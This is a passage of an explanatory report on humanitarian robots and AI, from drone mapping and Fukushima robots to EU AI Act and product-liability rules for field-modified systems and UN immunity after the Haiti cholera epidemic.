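Organisers of the 2026 exercise mostly flew drones over industrial and thinly populated areas to avoid public concern about privacy and safety. In a real disaster, however, responders want to see homes. An agency can still announce the flights beforehand, blur people before sharing the map, and delete the original photographs when it no longer needs them.

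People may also mistake an aid drone for a weapon. The Chinese company DJI made the drones used for 85% of the flights after Hurricane Ian, and soldiers in Ukraine have used its small consumer models to find targets and drop grenades. Someone who has lived through such attacks cannot tell from the ground what a small drone is carrying, so a mapping flight could scatter a food queue or draw fire from an armed group. Nobody knows how often this happens, because frightened people rarely report it to the pilot.

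Under the voluntary Humanitarian UAV Code of Conduct, drone operators should get official permission, consult local communities, take special care in conflicts and handle images responsibly. The code itself sets no penalty for operators who ignore it.

### Fukushima and the limits of a borrowed machine

Rescuers first used robots in a disaster at the World Trade Center in 2001, according to Texas A&M University (2021). In 2011, a tsunami wrecked the cooling systems of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The American company iRobot, best known for its vacuum cleaners, sent two PackBots and two larger Warriors, along with employees to train operators from TEPCO, the plant's owner. Armies used PackBots mostly for bomb disposal. A damaged reactor was a new setting for them, but iRobot had designed them to go where a person might die.

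On 17 April 2011, more than five weeks after the tsunami, operators drove PackBots into two of the reactor buildings. The robots measured up to 57 millisieverts of radiation an hour. At that rate, a worker would have reached the emergency limit at the time, 250 millisieverts, in under four and a half hours. These readings were valuable because TEPCO could use them to plan short visits by people. The PackBots did not repair the cooling systems, but they were not expected to.

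Thick concrete blocked radio signals, which limited how far the robots could go. In a third building, steam fogged the camera and the operators had to bring the robot back. Radiation gradually damages electronics, and technicians cannot simply take a contaminated robot to a workshop. The operators also had to learn to drive an unfamiliar machine during the emergency. Quince, a Japanese robot that entered later, used a cable to avoid the radio problem, but the cable failed that October, and its operators lost contact and had to leave it inside.

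### Snake robots in Venezuela and a truck for South Sudan

Two earthquakes struck northern Venezuela on 24 June 2026 and killed more than 5,000 people. Beatriz Gonzalez, a Venezuelan living in Atlanta, read about Carnegie Mellon University's snake robots while looking for technology that could help. The robots can crawl into gaps too narrow for people, and a front camera lets rescuers see inside. Gonzalez contacted Howie Choset, who leads the laboratory that built them, and within 24 hours his team and the robots were in Miami, waiting for a flight.

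The team searched several sites in the city of La Guaira between 30 June and 3 July and found no survivors. Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela* reports that ruling out places still helped search crews and reassured relatives. That is believable because crews can move on from a space they know is empty, although a camera can rule out only the parts it reaches. The university also acknowledges equipment failures, and one team member had to repair a robot during the searches.

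Three days is too short a time to judge the technology, and the team arrived six days after the earthquakes, when the chance of finding anyone alive was low. A fair test would put the robots on site in the first day or two and compare them with dogs, listening devices and cameras on poles. Rescuers saved nearly 6,500 people in Venezuela, so they already had methods that worked, at least for victims who were easier to reach.

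WFP already uses the Sherp, a Ukrainian amphibious truck, to carry food through swamps and floods in South Sudan, Sudan and Uganda. For a WFP project, the German Aerospace Centre is fitting a version with cameras, sensors and AI so that a person can drive it remotely from a control room in a shipping container. A driver would take the truck most of the way and get out before the most dangerous stretch. The centre has tested it in Germany and plans a field trial in Uganda in 2028, according to Geo News.

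Armin Wedler, who coordinates the project, said the truck could be made fully autonomous but that a human has to stay in control. It will work where there are no clear roads or lanes, and hungry crowds sometimes surround aid trucks. He doubts that software could ever handle such a crowd safely. AI is improving fast, so he may prove wrong, but caution is right for a vehicle this heavy among people on foot. Remote control also depends on a radio link, and if the link drops in the middle of a crowd, the truck has to stop safely on its own.

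### Who owned the machines, and who drove them?

People often speak of "AI robots" that companies "donate" to disasters. Most of the machines described here fit neither description well:

| Machine | How it reached the responders | Who or what was in control |
|---|---|---|
| Drones after Hurricane Ian | Agencies and other organisations on the team supplied them | Pilots flew by hand or programmed a route |
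| CLARKE | University researchers ran it for emergency managers | Software graded damage, and people checked it |
| PackBots at Fukushima | iRobot sent them and trained TEPCO's operators | Operators drove them remotely |
| Snake robots in Venezuela | University staff brought and operated them | A team member drove them remotely |
| WFP's adapted Sherp | WFP commissioned the German Aerospace Centre | A person will drive it remotely on dangerous stretches |

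Whether a robot is given, lent or sold matters most when it breaks. An agency that buys a robot can write repairs into the contract. If a university lends one and sends its own staff, as in Venezuela, the people who built it can fix it on the spot. An agency that accepts one as a gift becomes responsible for any future problems with it, often without any promise of help from the donor.

A remotely driven robot can also fail because its connection is poor or its operator is unskilled or exhausted, while an autonomous one can fail because its software can't handle what it encounters. CLARKE, the most autonomous system in the table, does not physically move anything.

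### What a donation leaves unpaid

Little has been published about what happens to robots that companies donate to aid agencies, so their running costs have to be inferred from other cases.

Training comes first and has to be repeated, because the people who learned to fly the drone will eventually leave. Batteries wear out much sooner than most managers expect. If a donated drone comes with five batteries, each good for 200 charges, a team that makes ten flights a day will use them up in 100 days. Lithium batteries can also catch fire, which makes them awkward to send by air and dangerous to throw away with ordinary rubbish.

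Spare machines are as important as spare parts. After Hurricane Ian, a software fault tilted the camera on one squad's drone to about 45 degrees instead of straight down, which ruined two mapping missions. Nobody could fix it, so the team switched to other drones. When another drone hit an obstacle indoors, the manufacturer replaced it the next day. Either incident could have left an agency with a single donated drone in a remote district unable to do any mapping.

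The donor may also keep control of the software. A drone may need an account to unlock it, a paid licence to turn photographs into maps, and updates to keep flying. CLARKE ran on a powerful desktop computer with a high-end gaming graphics card, and it needs an expert to check its output. The drone may be the cheapest part of such a system. Local staff who replace a part or change the software to keep a donated machine working may also become legally responsible for it.

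Medical equipment offers a comparison, though not direct evidence about robots. *Effectiveness of medical equipment donations to improve health systems* (Perry and Malkin, 2011) reports that about 38% of the 112,040 pieces of hospital equipment in inventories from poorer countries were out of service. The main reasons were a lack of training, poor equipment management and weak infrastructure, such as unreliable electricity. The figure was not limited to donated items, but the same problems would affect donated drones, which are probably harder to keep working than an infant incubator.

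An agency offered a free robot should ask the donor for several years of training, batteries, repairs and software, and for a promise to take the robot back at the end. If the donor refuses, the agency can work out these costs and compare them with hiring a drone crew when it needs one. It should turn down a robot it can't afford to run.

### Breakdowns and human error

Drones are fairly dependable when experienced pilots fly them. Florida's team lost two in 281 flights after Hurricane Ian, or about one in 140. One lost power over Fort Myers Beach, and neither it nor its data was recovered. The other hit an obstacle indoors.

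Mistakes by people were far more common. Murphy, Manzini and Peres, in *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, counted 51 human errors in 34 missions over the first four days of the response, an average of 1.5 per mission. None directly caused a drone to fail physically, though human error did cause four other failures. A safety record that lists only crashes would therefore omit most of these mistakes. They counted mistakes that affected the whole mission, including the delivery of data, because even a perfect flight is useless if nobody receives the map.

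Tiredness probably contributes to such errors. Drone crews in disasters often work long days without the legal limits on working hours that airline pilots have. Texas A&M Engineering's *Flying drones during disasters may be dangerously fatiguing* (2019) reports that researchers including Murphy recommended similar rest rules for drone pilots.

Blaming the operator can also hide bad design. Operator mistakes caused failures for many teams at a 2015 contest for disaster robots, according to *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), an account by one of the teams. That team's operator triggered the wrong movement, which the team thought a better control screen would have prevented. The robot also got tangled in debris, a situation the crew had never practised, and its motors overheated while they tried to free it. The crew were specialists who had built the robot themselves, so the maker of a donated machine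 should expect more mistakes from local staff with a few days' training.

### Should anyone test a prototype in a live disaster?

Researchers have a good reason to take unfinished machines to disasters, because exercises are a poor substitute. The 2026 exercise in Florida and Missouri realistically tested how people pass images along, but it included no disaster damage. Carnegie Mellon describes the Venezuelan deployment as a rare opportunity to learn how to improve its robots. If nobody tries prototypes in real collapses, rescuers might never get robots that work there.

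But a prototype can take up rescuers' time, seats on aircraft and space at the site when all are scarce, and it can give false hope to families who are watching. People under the rubble cannot consent to an experiment. Annan's rule that people in crisis should never be a test case would, if applied strictly, prohibit any first use.

The strict rule goes too far when the alternative is no search at all. A robot that enters a gap nobody else can reach may help and diverts little from other rescue work, provided that rescuers asked for it and can send it away. The case for using it is much weaker if a team has to stop digging to make room for it, or if a commander relies on it to declare a building empty.

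Murphy's group found a fairly safe way to test software during the 2024 hurricanes. Emergency managers chose the drone flights for their own purposes, and CLARKE only processed images that crews had already collected. The researchers checked its grades, withheld the inaccurate ones for Dekle Beach and published what had gone wrong. Developers cannot test a robot that crawls through rubble in the background like this, so they need to do more of their testing before they travel to a disaster.

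## Who is responsible once a system has been modified in the field?

Under European law, responsibility for a modified system depends largely on who controlled the part that failed. An aid agency that changes a product enough can take on the maker's legal duties, and a maker that can still update the software may remain liable long after giving the product away. These rules protect people in Europe much better than they protect the people most aid agencies serve. The main duties for high-risk AI do not begin until December 2027.

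### From the model developer to the operator

Suppose a European company donates a delivery drone to an NGO, which adapts it to carry medicine. If the drone causes an accident, the company, the NGO or both might have to answer for it.

A model developer trained the software that recognises obstacles, and the product maker built the drone around it. An integrator, perhaps a contractor or a volunteer engineer, fits the NGO's new parts and makes them work with the old ones. The maker is also the donor in this case, though a foundation might pay for the project too and press for a certain number of flights. The NGO decides where to fly and what to carry. A local partner employs the crew, and the operator launches the drone.

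One organisation can hold several of these roles. The IRC is both the integrator and the agency for Signpost's chatbot, because it wrote the instructions and runs the service. When different organisations hold the roles, it is easier for each to test only its own part. With a modified drone, for example, the maker tests the drone it shipped, the developer tests the model on stored images, and the operator learns to fly the drone it receives.

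### How far a change goes

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, sorts changes into four layers: the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, and human oversight. It does not rank them. The table below lists common field modifications roughly in order of their usual effect on behaviour, from smallest to largest.

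| Modification | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Display settings | Menus in Swahili | Little, if the translation is right |
| Thresholds and filters | A lower score counts as a fingerprint match | Existing kinds of error become more or less common |
| Prompts and documents | A chatbot gets new instructions and a local directory | Answers change, within the model's abilities |
| Connected systems | The chatbot can cancel appointments | A wrong answer becomes a wrong action |
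| Retraining | A damage model learns from local photographs | Any output may change, including ones that used to be right |
| Replaced model or part | A drone gets a new obstacle detector | The maker's tests no longer cover that part or how it works with the rest |
| New use | A mapping drone drops supplies | The maker may have tested nothing relevant |

This order is only a rule of thumb, because changing a single setting can do a lot of damage. If someone loosened the threshold in the refugee database described earlier, so that the false match rate rose from one in a million to one in 100,000, each search would produce about 11.3 false matches instead of 1.13, and staff would have ten times as many to investigate.

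Changing one system can also cause failures in another that nobody modified. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. If the first supplier recalibrates its model to make it more accurate, the scores mean something slightly different, and the alarm system may get worse. An aid agency would have the same problem if it improved its damage maps without checking the convoy planner that relies on them.

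Nor does every modification happen in the field. The supplier may make it remotely, as Cass did with Tessa.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for high-risk AI on the "provider", which develops a system or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority and has lighter duties. Both terms are in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the Act's definitions. An NGO that licenses a chatbot is normally a deployer.

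The European Commission's *Article 25*, from the same online edition, lists three ways in which a deployer or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- They put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- They make a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
- They change the intended purpose of some other system, such as a general-purpose chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

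A modification is substantial if it meets two conditions. First, the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Second, it affects compliance with those requirements or changes the purpose the provider assessed. *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may qualify. Changes that result from a system learning after its release do not qualify if the provider planned for and assessed them.

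Changes are therefore judged against the maker's paperwork, and CERRE points out that makers can choose how broadly to write it. If a biometrics company assesses a wide range of thresholds, an agency can adjust the threshold within that range without becoming the provider, but if the company assesses only the factory setting, the same adjustment might make the agency responsible for a new assessment.

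Changing a system's purpose probably matters most for aid agencies, because it requires no technical change to the model. In CERRE's example, a company that sends CVs to a general-purpose chatbot and prompts it for a ranked shortlist becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. The company's status is much less clear when staff with an ordinary chatbot licence sometimes use it to compare candidates, because the chatbot is then partly serving as a recruitment tool that nobody decided to build. AI agents complicate this further because they may take on high-risk tasks that no one assigned, and CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to that situation.

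Once someone else becomes the provider, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system. It must still hand over technical documents, explain known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. But it doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the supplier's terms could therefore leave an NGO with a provider's duties but without the documents it needs to meet them. However, the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the Commission's guidelines discuss the limits of suppliers relying on terms of use alone.

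### Which humanitarian uses are high-risk?

The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including biometrics, access to essential benefits, and migration. Humanitarian aid is not an area in itself. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list.

A system is high-risk if a public authority, or someone acting on its behalf, uses it to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance. This includes ranking applicants when there is not enough for everyone. If a Greek municipality hired an NGO to allocate social housing, and the NGO used AI to rank refugee families, that system would be high-risk. If the NGO ranked the same families for shelters paid for by private donations, the system probably would not be high-risk, because no public authority is involved, even though a wrong ranking would leave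 the families just as badly off.

Biometric registration is also a borderline case. The Act's category of "remote" biometric identification covers identifying people without their active involvement, and a refugee who presses a finger on a scanner is actively involved. But the Act has a separate category for identifying people in migration, asylum and border control, which could well include searching for duplicate registrations on behalf of a European asylum authority.

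The migration category does not cover systems intended only for search and rescue. If a coastguard buys a drone system to find people in the water and later uses it for border control too, the coastguard may become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it hasn't changed any code. This is a good rule, because using the system for border control creates new risks for the people it detects.

Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system off the list, but the Commission's draft exempts some tools that only prepare material for a decision. These include software that translates applications for public assistance, on the grounds that the translation is not decisive. That seems too lenient when the applicants are refugees, because an official who can't read the original can't easily notice an error, and Respond Crisis Translation has blamed asylum refusals on mistranslation.

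### The dates, and who is covered

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 anyway. An NGO that installs a flawed system in 2027 may therefore never have to meet the high-risk requirements if it leaves the system unchanged, but it might have to if it redesigns the system to fix the flaw. The exemption saves suppliers from having to recertify everything at once, but it also gives agencies an incentive to put off improvements.

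Drones largely fall outside this scheme. The Act treats them as products governed mainly by their own sector's law, and only a few of its articles, not including Article 25, apply to them directly. Regulators must instead take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules. The 2026 changes moved machinery to the same group, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, so many ground robots will probably be treated the same way.

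The Act covers deployers based in the EU and providers anywhere who supply the EU market, according to Slaughter and May. A French NGO that runs a high-risk system in Chad is arguably covered as a deployer, but its Chadian partner probably is not. It is less clear whether the NGO could be a provider there, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to use in the Union. The Act works mainly through compliance duties and fines, so an injured person would have to seek compensation elsewhere.

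### Liability for a defective product

In the EU, a person hurt by a product can claim under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It covers products that go on the EU market or into service from 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless.

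Software now counts as a product, and so does something a company gives away in the course of its business. The drone's maker therefore cannot escape a claim just because the drone was a gift. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers made and supplied it outside any commercial activity.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of personal files. It can therefore help a person injured by a drone, but it leaves out much of the harm discussed so far. Someone who misses an asylum deadline because of a chatbot has no claim under it for the loss of legal status, and neither does someone whose records leak, though both may have claims under other laws.

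A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A maker that can still send updates can therefore remain responsible after delivery.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or changes or increases an existing one. DataGuidance, a legal information service, explains that a software update can meet this test just as a new part can.

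Two uncertainties make this rule hard to apply to an NGO. The first is what "outside the maker's control" means. Under the definition, the maker has control if it authorises or consents to a change, but also if it can supply software updates. If the definition is read literally, an internet-connected drone might stay within its maker's control for years, whatever the NGO does to it. The courts will have to decide how broadly to interpret it.

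The NGO might also argue that it is not liable under the directive because it does not supply or use the drone commercially. The EU's *Blue Guide* to product rules says that a non-profit can act commercially, depending on factors such as how regularly it supplies goods, but in principle excludes occasional supplies by charities. An NGO that flies a drone every day under a government contract would have a weaker argument than one that borrowed a drone for a week after a flood. If the NGO does not count as a manufacturer, the injured person can still sue it for negligence under national law, but must prove that it was careless.

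### What supplier terms can shift

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter, come with licences that handle risk in very different ways. The Apache License 2.0, which many developers choose, allows almost any use. It supplies the software "as is", with no promise that it works, and excludes the contributors' liability as far as the law allows. An NGO that puts such a model in a drone is therefore permitted to do so but has very little legal protection under the licence if the model fails.

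Meta's 2024 licence also provides its Llama 3.2 models "as is", but it forbids some uses. These include operating transport technologies or heavy machinery where there is a risk of death or injury, which could plausibly cover a drone. Users must also indemnify Meta, covering claims that others bring against it over their use of the model. Companies based mainly in the EU get no licence for the versions that can process images. A volunteer could download the model in minutes without noticing these terms.

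These terms mostly determine how the organisations split liability among themselves. Under the Product Liability Directive, a contract cannot limit what a manufacturer owes the injured person, so the bystander can ignore an "as is" clause. The indemnity may still greatly increase what the NGO pays. Suppose a court holds the manufacturer and the NGO jointly liable for €400,000. The bystander can collect the whole sum from the manufacturer. If national law divides the blame equally, the manufacturer can then recover €200,000 from the NGO. But if the NGO signed a donation agreement promising to cover all claims involving a modified drone, the manufacturer may demand the full €400,000.

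Before accepting a free drone, an NGO should therefore check carefully for an indemnity clause. It could ask the maker to limit the indemnity to faults in parts the NGO has changed, which is close to what the directive provides.

### The drone and the bystander

Suppose the drone reaches the EU market in 2027, and the NGO uses it after an earthquake in an EU country. As supplied, the drone lands before releasing its load. The NGO replaces the obstacle-detection model with one trained on local streets, and fits a new release mechanism that drops a two-kilogram box from ten metres so the drone doesn't have to land on rubble. One of these boxes hits a woman standing below.

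The new release almost certainly changes the hazard. Ignoring air resistance, the box lands at about 14 metres a second, or 50 kilometres an hour. Unless the maker foresaw mid-air drops, this is very likely a substantial modification. Who answers for the injury then depends on what went wrong:

| What failed | Who probably answers under the directive | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| An original motor | The maker | Part numbers, maintenance records, the failed motor |
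| The new detection model | The NGO or its integrator, unless the maker approved the change | Model version, test results, messages with the maker |
| The operator, through poor training | Nobody, unless the product or its instructions were also defective | Training records, manual, flight log |
| The maker's later update | The maker, though it may dispute the cause | Update history, recorded video, both software versions |

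If the motor was defective from the start, the NGO can defend itself by showing that the defect was in a part its changes did not affect. That defence fails if the new release was heavy enough to overload the motor.

Liability for a fault in the new model depends largely on whether the maker agreed to the swap. An email in which one of its engineers says "this should work" might be enough to bring the change within the maker's control. A commercial developer that supplied the model could also be liable as the maker of a defective component, but a hobbyist who published it for free would not be. The NGO might then be the only one of the three the woman can claim from.

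If the crew pressed the release too early, the injured woman would have to sue the operator or their employer for negligence, because bad flying is not a product defect. Often there will be two causes. If the drone failed to warn of a person below and the operator also failed to look, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes her by blaming the operator, and can only try to recover some of the money afterwards.

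Responsibility is hardest to assign when a failure follows an update from the maker. For example, the maker might change how the camera handles bright light. Its own detection model still works well, but the NGO's model, trained on images taken before the change, stops detecting people in sunlight. The maker will say the update was safe for the drone it supplied, while the NGO will say its drone was safe until the update. Courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with the drone, so the maker's position is much weaker if it knew the NGO had replaced the maker's model, or if it advertises the drone as open to other companies' models.

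### The records that would settle it

Engineers can often separate these causes by replaying the drone's recorded video through each combination of model and camera software. Suppose they get this result:

| Detection model | Before the maker's update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Detects the woman | Detects the woman |
| NGO's replacement | Detects the woman | Misses her |

Neither change alone caused the miss, so the maker and the NGO share responsibility. If the replacement had missed her in both columns, the swap would be the likely cause. If both models had missed her only after the update, the engineers would suspect the update, and if every combination had detected her, they would investigate the release or the operator. The test is much better than having the two organisations accuse each other, but it is not perfect, because a drone with the original model might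 have taken a different path and never filmed her.

Investigators can compare the system before and after a modification only if somebody kept the video, both models and both versions of the camera software. The NGO should identify each model file by more than a name like "detector_final". It should record the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents that in practice changes whenever the file does. The flight log should show which version was running, every setting, when the operator pressed the release, and what the software detected. Separate records should show who approved each modification, what they tested, and who had been trained on the new release rather than the old one.

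The maker may hold some of these records on its own servers. In an EU court, an injured person with a plausible claim can ask for their disclosure, and if the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. The court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the injury, if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. An NGO that counts as the manufacturer faces the same presumptions, so it could lose a case because it kept poor records.

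Deployers of high-risk AI will have to keep the system's logs, as JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* notes, but the AI Act's minimum is only six months. An injured person has three years to sue, counted from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. A deployer that deletes its logs after six months may do so before the injured person finds a lawyer. Keeping all the video for years would create the privacy problems that survey drones already raise. A sensible compromise is to keep version and flight records for as long as a claim is possible, and video only from flights where something went wrong.

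### If the accident happens outside Europe

Most humanitarian drones fly outside the EU. If the maker ships the drone straight from its factory to Malawi, it has never put that drone on the EU market, and the bystander probably cannot claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive.

The answer is less clear if the NGO received the drone in Germany and took it to Malawi itself. A European court would first have to decide which country's law applies. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, product claims generally follow the law of the injured person's home country if the product was marketed there. If it wasn't, the court applies the law of the country where the product was acquired. That could lead to German law, and so to the directive, but the court would have to decide whether this rule suits a bystander who never acquired anything. Few injured people could afford to bring such a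 case. If the operator worked for a UN agency, immunity might block a claim against the agency.

New York's courts treat modified products differently. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand in a plastic-moulding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. The court held that a manufacturer is not liable for the design of a safe product if a later modification substantially alters it and causes the injury, even if the modification was foreseeable. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder with its guard removed, the same court added that a manufacturer can still be liable for failing to warn about the dangers of a foreseeable modification.

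Under that approach, the drone's maker would have a good defence if the new release caused the injury. But if the maker knew that NGOs often fitted such releases, it might have had to warn them about falling loads. Such a duty would be useful for humanitarian work everywhere, because a warning is easy for the maker to give and reaches the operator before the accident.

### Liability is not the same as blame

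A manufacturer can legally owe compensation without having done anything wrong, because it put the product on the market and can spread the cost over its customers. Conversely, a donor who insists on 50 flights a month but refuses to pay for training may have no legal liability, yet deserve a good share of the blame when an untrained operator hurts someone.

Blame should depend on what people knew, what they could have done about it and how free they were to refuse. By that standard, the operator is often the wrong person to blame first. A drone operator may have had two days' training and have a supervisor waiting for her to deliver medicine. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. An operator who ignores a crowd below the drone is still at fault, but the people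 who sent her out unprepared are usually more at fault.

The people involved could know that someone should test the new detector with the new release, and again after each update, without predicting exactly how it would fail. This case therefore gives little support to the argument, made by some philosophers, that learning systems create a "responsibility gap" because nobody can fully predict what they will do.

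Whoever decides to fly the modified drone, here the NGO, has the main duty to do that testing. The NGO is the only organisation that knows about all the changes and can keep the drone on the ground. This puts the heaviest burden on an organisation with far less money and expertise than the maker, which is a good reason for the maker and donor to help. They share the blame if they know about the modification and refuse. The NGO's limited resources still don't justify flying an untested drone over people who never agreed to the risk.

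## Can a person harmed by an aid agency's system obtain a remedy?

Whether a harmed person can obtain a remedy depends on who ran the system. If it was an NGO or a company, she can at least try to sue. National courts normally refuse to hear cases against UN agencies. A refugee can get a corrected record or an apology through UNHCR's own procedure, but not compensation.

Suppose a fingerprint reader wrongly rejects a refugee. Nobody scans her iris instead, and she goes home without $60 worth of food. She then buys the food on credit for $70. The case is invented, but refugees in Dadaab have described the first part of it.

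### Immunity, and the promise that goes with it

Section 2 of the UN General Assembly's *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations* (1946) gives the UN immunity from "every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives that immunity in a particular case. Even after a waiver, a successful claimant cannot seize the UN's money or vehicles. UNHCR is part of the UN and has this immunity. WFP, a joint programme of the UN and its Food and Agriculture Organization, has similar protection.

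The UN's immunity is meant to let it work in countries whose governments dislike what it does. Without it, a government angry that UNHCR was protecting its opponents could get a friendly judge to freeze the agency's bank accounts. The Convention gives the Secretary-General a duty to waive an individual official's immunity if the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN, but Section 2 contains no such duty for the organisation itself.

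Section 29 balances the UN's immunity by obliging it to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for private-law disputes, such as those over an unpaid bill or a car crash. According to the United Nations' *Procedures in place for implementation of article VIII, section 29* (1995), suppliers got binding arbitration, insurers handled most road accidents involving UN vehicles, and peacekeeping missions had internal boards to review claims for injury or damage. For accidents on UN premises outside New York, the UN promised arbitration if negotiations failed, but it had written no special procedure because such claims were rare.

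A company that sells UNHCR a fingerprint reader can use the arbitration clause in its contract to pursue an unpaid invoice, but a woman whom the device rejects has no contract with UNHCR and so cannot take the agency to arbitration.

Her claim also may not fall under Section 29. A complaint that staff carelessly failed to offer an iris scan looks like ordinary negligence, but the UN could reply that nobody has a legal right to a ration, or that she is really objecting to its policy of using biometrics. In 1995 the UN was already refusing to arbitrate "political or policy-related grievances", mostly meaning complaints about decisions of the Security Council or General Assembly. Its lawyers interpreted that category much more broadly in response to claims over the cholera epidemic in Haiti.

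### Cholera in Haiti

In October 2010, UN peacekeepers arrived in Haiti from Nepal, where there had been a cholera outbreak. A contractor emptied their camp's waste tanks, found the disposal pit full and dumped the sewage, which flowed into a river that people drank from. By May 2016, the UN had recorded 9,145 deaths and almost 780,000 infections. *Extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2016), a report to the General Assembly by the UN's independent expert on poverty, gives these details.

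About 5,000 victims petitioned the UN in November 2011 for a fair hearing, compensation, prevention and a public apology. According to the Institute for Justice & Democracy in Haiti, whose lawyers represented them, they also asked for the standing claims commission required by the UN's agreement with Haiti (IJDH, 2020). Sixteen months later, the UN replied that the claims were "not receivable" because considering them would involve reviewing "political and policy matters". It then refused mediation and a meeting.

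Alston finds this legally unconvincing, and he seems right. The victims accused the UN of failing to screen its troops and dispose of sewage safely, and a company or landowner would owe its neighbours much the same care. Almost any negligence claim requires reviewing the defendant's internal policies, so if that makes a claim political, hardly anyone could claim damages from the UN.

The victims sued in New York. The UN did not appear, but the US government argued on its behalf. The victims mainly argued that the UN keeps its immunity only if it offers another way to settle claims. The Second Circuit appeals court rejected this in *Georges v. United Nations* (2016). Section 2 names one exception to immunity, an express waiver, and the judges inferred that there are no others. They also found no wording that made immunity under Section 2 conditional on Section 29. The victims cited the UN's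 own assurance to the International Court of Justice that immunity "does not leave a plaintiff without remedy". The judges replied that this showed, at most, that the UN had an obligation to provide a remedy.

The UN can therefore owe people a remedy, fail to provide one and remain immune, at least in American courts. Victims in another case, *LaVenture et al v. United Nations*, argued that the UN had expressly waived its immunity by repeatedly promising to accept liability for damage its peacekeepers caused. A federal district court dismissed that case too, according to the Second Circuit's opinion in *LaVenture v. United Nations*. Alston warns that courts elsewhere may not follow the American ones.

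Fear of the cost explains much of the UN's resistance. At the amounts claimed in court, compensation would have totalled almost $40 billion, nearly five times the annual peacekeeping budget. But the General Assembly had already capped most peacekeeping claims at $50,000 each, with awards based on local standards. Paying that maximum for every recorded death would have cost about $457 million. This figure excludes people who fell ill. Alston suggests that aid programmes might partly replace individual payments to them.

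Instead, the UN accepted "moral responsibility" and asked governments for donations. It wanted $400 million over two years and had about 2% of that by February 2017, according to Jamaica Observer (2017). The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026) shows that its cholera fund had received $21.9 million by the end of 2025, with no contributions that year, and had 56 cents left. The total received is about $28 for each infection recorded by 2016, and it also had to pay for the emergency cholera response. Some donors gave money outside the fund. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists the part of the fund closest to compensation as "community assistance and reconciliation".

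Three years after the UN launched this approach, lawyers for the victims called it "fundamentally inadequate" in the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Violations of the right to effective remedy*. They were advocates, but the accounts support their criticism. When a programme relies on voluntary donations, victims have no claim they can enforce if the donations do not come.

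The cholera case involved a far greater disaster than a missed ration, and it did not involve AI. It matters to the woman at the food distribution because the cholera victims had advantages she lacks. The evidence against the UN was unusually strong, the victims had skilled lawyers and the press supported them.

### If somebody else ran the reader

The ICRC is a private association under Swiss law, so the 1946 Convention does not cover it. Its privileges and immunities depend on agreements with individual countries, so the chances in court of someone harmed by its system would depend on where they were. *Basic principles of data protection*, a chapter of the handbook on data protection in humanitarian action, notes that an organisation's legal status may also limit people's right to see their data. The ICRC has its own independent commission for data complaints, but the person could not normally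 ask a national judge to overrule it.

She would have a better chance against an NGO. A French NGO that handles refugees' data in Chad generally has to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even though the refugees have never been to Europe. Under the GDPR she could complain to a regulator or sue for compensation, including for distress. She would have to prove that the NGO broke the rules, for example by keeping an unusable fingerprint on file after she had reported it. It would also be hard to find a lawyer in France to recover $70.

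An NGO working for the UN is still subject to national law. The model data agreement on the UN Partner Portal refers to the data-protection laws that apply to the partner. Even organisations that raise money for UNHCR can have stricter legal duties than UNHCR. In UK for UNHCR's *Appropriate Policy Document* (2023), the British charity accepts that it must follow the UK GDPR when it handles job applicants' data. A refugee whom UNHCR has fingerprinted therefore lacks the access to a regulator that an applicant for a fundraising job in London has.

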